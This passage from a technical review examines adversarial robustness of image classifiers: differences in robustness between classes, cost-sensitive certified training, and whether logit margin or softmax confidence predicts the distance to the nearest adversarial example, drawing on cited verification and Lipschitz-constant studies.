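Benz, Zhang and colleagues came to a different view in an earlier study based on ordinary accuracy and attacks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) concluded that class differences come from the dataset, not from the architecture or the training settings. They measured how far each class's accuracy lies above or below the network's average, then compared networks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two networks have the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, all pairs of architectures scored above 0.93. Cats and dogs did worst, which they attribute to the features the two classes share.

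But on MNIST the two architectures tested had a similarity of only 0.64, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Digits may have no class as hard as the cat class, in which case the differences between individual networks would matter more.

More recently, *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) scored 17 robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks class by class. Cats again did worst, with the lowest score on 13 of the 17 networks, while cars had the highest on ten. The paper describes the scores as certified lower bounds on L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), but this is doubtful. An image's score is about 1.25 times the gap between the probability of the correct class and the highest probability of any other. Those probabilities depend on a scaling factor called the temperature, which the paper tunes so that the ranking of networks agrees with their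 ordinary accuracy. Changing the temperature changes the score but none of the network's answers, so the true distances stay the same. The score therefore can't be a valid bound at every temperature, and it is safer to read the class figures as average confidence.

Shah and colleagues also found larger gaps between the best and worst class on more robust networks. They measured the gap in absolute terms, so it would grow even if every class's score rose by the same percentage.

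Benz and colleagues also found that adversarial training widens class differences. On unchanged CIFAR-10 images, the worst class was about 9 points below average with standard training and about 30 points below with adversarial training. The comparison under attack is harder to interpret because the gap between two classes, like the gap between two networks, depends on the attack radius. For example, if the exact radii in two classes are log-normal with medians of 0.04 and 0.06 and a spread of 0.5, the classes' robust accuracies differ by 0.7 points at an attack radius of 0.012, 31 points at 0.05, and 0.7 points at 0.2. When a standard network fails on nearly every image at the chosen attack radius, its classes show almost no gap, even if their exact radii are very different. Exact radii by class for standard and adversarially trained versions of the same network would show whether adversarial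 training also widens class differences in robustness, but the 2024 study covers only standard training.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, compute, without sampling images, the smallest logit margin at which a given kind of change cannot alter the network's answer for any input of a given class. In one example, they asked at what margin a black 3-by-3 square in the centre of the image could no longer make a convolutional MNIST network read a 2 as a 3. Their verifier found the exact threshold within three hours, while sampling methods gave a value three times too low. The threshold covers every possible input, including noise that no person would call a 2, so real 2s may be safe at much smaller margins.

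### Training for chosen classes

Zhang and Evans argued that some mistakes matter more than others, and changed certified training to reflect this. For each image, they add to the ordinary loss a penalty proportional to

ln( 1 + Σ Cₖ · e^(−Jₖ) )

where the sum runs over the wrong classes k, Jₖ is a proven lower bound on the margin over class k, and Cₖ is the cost of that mistake. Suppose a 9 has a bound of −0.5 against 4 and 2 against 1. If both mistakes cost 1, the penalty is 1.02. If only the 1 matters, it is 0.13, and training has little reason to do anything more for this image.

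The table gives the share of MNIST images that they could not certify against the chosen mistakes at a radius of 0.2.

| Mistakes that count | Ordinary certified training | Class-specific training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 read as 2 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 8 read as anything else | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| Anything else read as 8 | 5.24% | 0.54% |
| The ten most vulnerable pairs | 11.14% | 7.02% |
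| Odd digits read as anything else | 14.45% | 9.97% |

Error on unchanged images stayed close to the original 3.39%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the uncertified share for dogs fell from 57.2% to 28.9%.

The gains shrink as the list of mistakes grows, from 90% for a single pair to about 30% for half of all pairs. This suggests that the network mostly shifts its robustness to the pairs the penalty covers. The penalty does not protect the other pairs, and the published tables give robust error only for the chosen mistakes. The figures are also upper bounds of the kind that Tjeng and colleagues found to overstate the true error, so part of the improvement could come from tighter proofs instead of larger radii.

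*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reports a better trade-off with a method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each image. The method improved robustness against the chosen mistakes by about 20% over the best standard robust training while maintaining overall certified accuracy.

Making classes more equally robust has lowered overall robustness. Benz and colleagues raised the weight of each below-average class by 0.05 after every pass through the data and lowered the weights of the others by the same amount. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, this cut the gap between the worst class's accuracy under attack and the average from over 30 points to about 15. Robust accuracy for cats, the worst class, rose by around 7 points, but overall robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. The other nine classes must therefore have lost about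 10 points each on average, which accounts for much of the narrowing.

Shah and colleagues list seven later methods that train for more equal robustness, two of them from 2025, but none offers certified results. Bosman and colleagues announced in 2024 that they were measuring radii on networks retrained for fairness and extending the class comparison to traffic signs. The traffic-sign sample in their 2025 article is far too small for that comparison. The dataset has 43 classes, so 100 test images provide only about two per class, and about 45 of the 903 possible pairs of classes would look significantly different by chance.

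## Does a confident prediction mean a distant adversarial example?

A confident prediction doesn't necessarily mean that the nearest adversarial example is far away. Rescaling a network's scores can push its confidence to almost 100% without moving any adversarial example. Within one network, the logit margin guarantees a minimum distance, but that distance also depends on how steeply the margin can fall near the image. In one large comparison, images with larger margins tended to be farther from an error on most of the robustly trained colour-image networks, at least as measured by an attack.

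### From scores to confidence

The softmax function turns a network's raw scores z₁ to zₙ into probabilities. Class i receives

e^(zᵢ) / ( e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ) )

and the largest of these probabilities is the confidence. With two classes, confidence depends only on the logit margin m and equals 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), so a margin of 2 gives 88%.

With more than two classes, confidence depends on the scores of all the classes, not just on the margin m between the top two. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that confidence with n classes always lies between 1 / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−m)) and 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). For ten classes and a margin of 2, that range is 45% to 88%. A larger margin can even come with lower confidence. An image with a margin of 2 and only one serious rival to the top class gets about 88%, while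 an image with a margin of 3 and all nine other classes tied for second gets 69%.

The ratio between the two highest probabilities avoids this problem because it always equals e^m. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) measures confidence by this ratio and states that a ratio of 25 implies a probability above 95%. That is true for two classes, but with ten classes the same ratio guarantees only 74%.

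### The same network at five times the scale

Multiplying all the weights and constants in a network's last layer by 5 makes every score five times as large but doesn't change the order of the classes at any input. The same adversarial examples therefore remain, and every radius stays the same. With two classes, a margin of 2 becomes 10, which raises confidence from 88% to 99.995%.

With ten classes, rescaling can also change which of two images gets the more confident prediction. After multiplication by 5, the image with nine tied rivals overtakes the image with one serious rival, with a confidence of 99.9997% against 99.995%. Rescaling never changes the order of the margins, so the margin is the better quantity to compare with a radius.

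The scale of the scores depends partly on how long the network was trained. For a correctly classified image, the usual loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so longer training can raise confidence simply by enlarging the scores.

### What a margin does guarantee

Take one rival class, and let m be the margin over it at the image. Now move in a straight line from the image to any altered version in which no pixel has changed by more than r. At each point on the way, the margin falls at most as fast as the sum of the absolute slopes there allows. If S is the largest such sum anywhere within distance r, the whole move lowers the margin by at most r·S. The rival cannot catch up while r·S is smaller than m, so

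targeted radius ≥ m / S

provided that S covers the whole region out to that distance. The smallest result over all rivals is a lower bound on the exact robust radius. The linear formula from earlier uses the slopes at the image itself and gives an estimate, while this bound uses the steepest slopes nearby and gives a guarantee. Multiplying all scores by 5 multiplies both m and S by 5, so the guarantee stays the same, as it should.

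In the two-pixel network from the first section,

g = 1 + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

the absolute slopes sum to 0 when both units are off, to 2 when only the first is on, and to 4 whenever the second is on. Dividing the margin by 4 therefore gives a safe radius at every input where g is positive.

| Input | Margin | Confidence | Guaranteed radius | Exact radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.35) | 1.0 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
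| (0.1, 0.1) | 1.0 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| (0, 0) | 1.0 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 1.3 | 79% | 0.325 | 0.475 |
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 88% | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Three of these inputs have the same margin, but their radii range from 0.40 to 0.75. The input (0, 0) has half the margin of (1, 0) but is farther from an error. Both pixels of (0, 0) have to brighten by 0.5 before the second unit switches on and the margin starts to fall.

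How well the margin ranks images therefore depends on how much this steepness varies. Let s be the average rate at which the margin m falls on the way to the nearest adversarial example, so that the radius is m / s. If log m and log s are independent and have equal spreads, the correlation between log m and the log of the radius is 0.71. If log s has half the spread of log m, the correlation rises to 0.89. The correlation falls if confident images also tend to have steep surroundings. For example, it is 0.5 if log m and log s have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.5 with each other.

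### Finding the steepest slope

Mathematicians call S the local Lipschitz constant of the margin. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that it equals the largest sum of absolute slopes even for ReLU networks, whose slopes jump wherever a unit switches. For L1 distance, the matching quantity is the largest absolute slope of any single pixel. They also presented LipMIP, which they describe as the first method to compute the constant exactly for these two distances. LipMIP encodes the slope calculation layer by layer, using a 0-or-1 variable for the state of each ReLU, and a solver finds the largest possible sum. If the solver stops early, it still returns a valid upper limit on S, which gives a smaller but correct guaranteed radius.

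Ordinary software can get the slope wrong at the points where a unit switches. The expression 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but Jordan and Dimakis note that the widely used library PyTorch returns 2 at zero. They proved that a ReLU network with randomly drawn weights avoids this problem with probability 1.

The exact calculation takes exponential time in the worst case. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, under a standard assumption about computation, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even an approximate answer within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

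Multiplying together the most that each layer can amplify a change gives an upper limit with much less computation. In the two-pixel network, the first layer can double a change and the second can triple it, which gives 6 instead of 4 and lowers the guarantee at (0.5, 0.2) from 0.325 to 0.217. In deep networks the excess builds up with every layer, and Weng and colleagues found that such products often give guaranteed radii close to zero. Fast-Lip, one of their fast methods, instead bounds the slopes near the image by working out which units can switch there. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) added a test that can confirm whether an upper limit is exact. Their calculations are too slow for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically around the image.

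Even an exact S doesn't give an exact radius, as the table shows. If the radius is the goal and the network is small enough for LipMIP, it usually makes more sense to run a complete verifier directly.

### How confident is confident enough?

A verifier can also search for a confidence level above which no permitted change to any input can alter the network's answer. A guarantee that covers all inputs needs such a threshold, because every network that predicts more than one class has inputs right next to its decision boundary.

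Cheng and colleagues studied a network with 27 inputs and 15 hidden units that steers an agent in a simple game. They considered every possible input for which one class was more probable than each other class by at least a given ratio. They then found the smallest L1 change to any of these inputs that made at least two other classes at least as probable as the original top class.

| Probability ratio | Margin | Smallest L1 change | Change per unit of margin |
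|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.154 | 1.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.182 | 0.301 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.767 | 1.9 |
| 1.7 | 0.531 | 1.273 | 2.4 |

The distance grows with confidence, but it could not have shrunk, because a higher ratio excludes some inputs and the minimum over fewer inputs can't be smaller. Only the rate of growth is informative, and it varies even on this tiny network. In four further results, from networks for simulated highway driving, the change per unit of margin ranged from 1.0 to 16. The distances also overstate robustness, because only one other class, not two, has to overtake for the answer to change.

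Athavale and colleagues set thresholds on softmax confidence. They verified networks of up to 50 units on tables of personal data instead of images. Their method runs two copies of the network and searches for two similar inputs that get different answers, at least one of them with confidence above the threshold. For a network that rates credit risk from German data, they found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7. At 0.75, they proved that no counterexample exists, even for large changes to the inputs.

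This threshold is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores. The credit network has two classes, so a confidence of 75% corresponds to a margin of 1.1 between their scores. Multiplying the scores by 5 would move the threshold to 99.6%, and dividing them by 5 would move it to 55%, without changing any of the network's answers. Athavale and colleagues themselves warn that a network can pass such a test by never being confident.

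They report that three other networks are robust at every confidence above 0.5. Two of these have only two classes, so their confidence is above 0.5 everywhere except at an exact tie. Taken literally, the result means that no small change to a numerical input ever alters these two networks' answers, which is possible only if no change to the numerical inputs alone, however large, alters them. One of the two predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, with 77% accuracy. Always answering "no" would be right for about three quarters of the people in the dataset, so the network may be robust mainly because it nearly always gives the same answer.

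The method doesn't extend to ordinary image classifiers. It replaces softmax with an approximation whose error grows with the number of classes, and the threshold it can certify is the one it checks plus that error. The error is 0.17 with three classes and 0.5 with ten. Since the method must also check a confidence above 0.5, it could not certify any threshold below 100% with ten classes.

### Margin thresholds on image classifiers

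Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid softmax by defining confidence as the logit margin. The table gives their results for l-infinity changes, averaged over pairs of an original class and a wrong class. Each margin is a percentage of the largest margin that any input can produce for the original class. A range means the verifier had not found the exact threshold within three hours. Only the first network had adversarial training. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

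| Network | Permitted change | Threshold for all inputs | Highest margin in the dataset | Highest margin of an image found to flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 100 units | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 26% |
| MNIST, fully connected, 100 units | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 42% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 550 units | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 12% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 550 units | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% | 18% |
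| MNIST, convolutional, 2,077 units | 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 12% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, 550 units | 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% | 16% |

For changes of up to 0.1, both thresholds are above the highest margin in the dataset, so on average over the class pairs, the proof doesn't protect any real images. For changes of up to 0.05, two networks have thresholds low enough to protect at least the most confident real images, and the other two results are undecided.

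These thresholds also cover meaningless noise, so real images may be safe at smaller margins. The last column, which comes from sampling 70,000 dataset images, supports this. In the three cases where the verifier narrowed the threshold to within a percentage point, the most confident image found to flip had only about half the margin that the proof requires. Sampling can miss vulnerable images, so the column's figures are not guarantees.

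A margin means little without its scale, as two of these networks show. The largest possible margin is 3.3 on the adversarially trained network and 38.6 on the 550-unit MNIST network. A margin of about 2.7 is enough to guarantee that no change of up to 0.1 flips the first network's prediction, while the second network needs a margin somewhere between 19 and 23. So a change of 0.1 can still flip some predictions that the second network makes with more than 99.99999% confidence. The two networks also differ in architecture and training, so scale isn't the only reason for the difference.

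The threshold also depends on the wrong class and the kind of change. On the 550-unit network, painting a black 5-by-5 square in the middle of the image can't turn a 5 into a 4 if the margin is above 2, but ruling out a change to a 0 requires a margin above 13. For shifts of one to three pixels in each direction, the average threshold is 93% of the largest possible margin on this network and 99% on the 2,077-unit network. So over all possible inputs, even very high confidence gives almost no protection against a small shift.

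### Does the margin rank images correctly?

Inputs above a threshold are safe, but the threshold doesn't rank the inputs below it, where most real images may lie. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) studied this ranking in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*. They call a network margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the larger logit margin also has the larger radius. They proved that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every radius, some cut-off on the margin perfectly separates robust from non-robust inputs.

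Real networks meet the condition only approximately, so Ngnawé and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how closely they meet it. This is the share of image pairs whose order is the same by margin as by distance, minus the share whose order is opposite. They tested robustly trained networks on 10,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Most networks showed a strong correlation, up to 0.86, which means that about 93% of pairs had the same order by both measures.

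In two CIFAR-10 networks, the margin correlated much more weakly with the distance. Using the margin to catch 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 would also flag a very large share of the safe ones. For such networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional model that predicts the distance using the network's internal features, and its predictions correlated better with the distance than the margin did.

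Limiting how steep a network can be doesn't make it margin-consistent, because ranking images correctly requires the steepness to be similar from image to image. Suppose the absolute slopes never sum to more than 40. An image with a radius of 0.05 can then have a margin of at most 2, and an image with a radius of 0.10 a margin of at most 4. Their actual margins could be 1.8 and 1, which are within these limits but put the images in the wrong order.

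The main obstacle to inferring distance from confidence is probably that pixel changes of the same size move the features farther for some images than for others. The last layer is less likely to be the problem. In the space of features that feed into it, an image's distance to the boundary with a rival class is exactly its margin over that class divided by a constant for that pair of classes. If these constants are all equal, the margin ranks images perfectly by their distance in feature space.

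All the distances in this comparison are estimates from an attack. Ngnawé and colleagues used FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer, and checked it against AutoAttack. The two attacks' robust accuracies at 8/255 differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. This check can't reveal adversarial examples that both attacks missed. Typical attack errors are small compared with the spread of radii between images, so they probably don't change the ranking much, but individual images could be ranked far too high or too low.

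The result also covers only robustly trained networks. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that distances may not mean much on fragile networks, where every image is vulnerable at the usual radii. A normally trained network could have far more uneven slopes, and its margins could rank images much less accurately.

None of these studies correlates confidence or margin with exact radii over a test set. Doing so would take little extra work, because both Bosman et al. and Marro and Lombardi have already computed exact radii for many images on small networks, and computing an image's margin takes a single run of the network.
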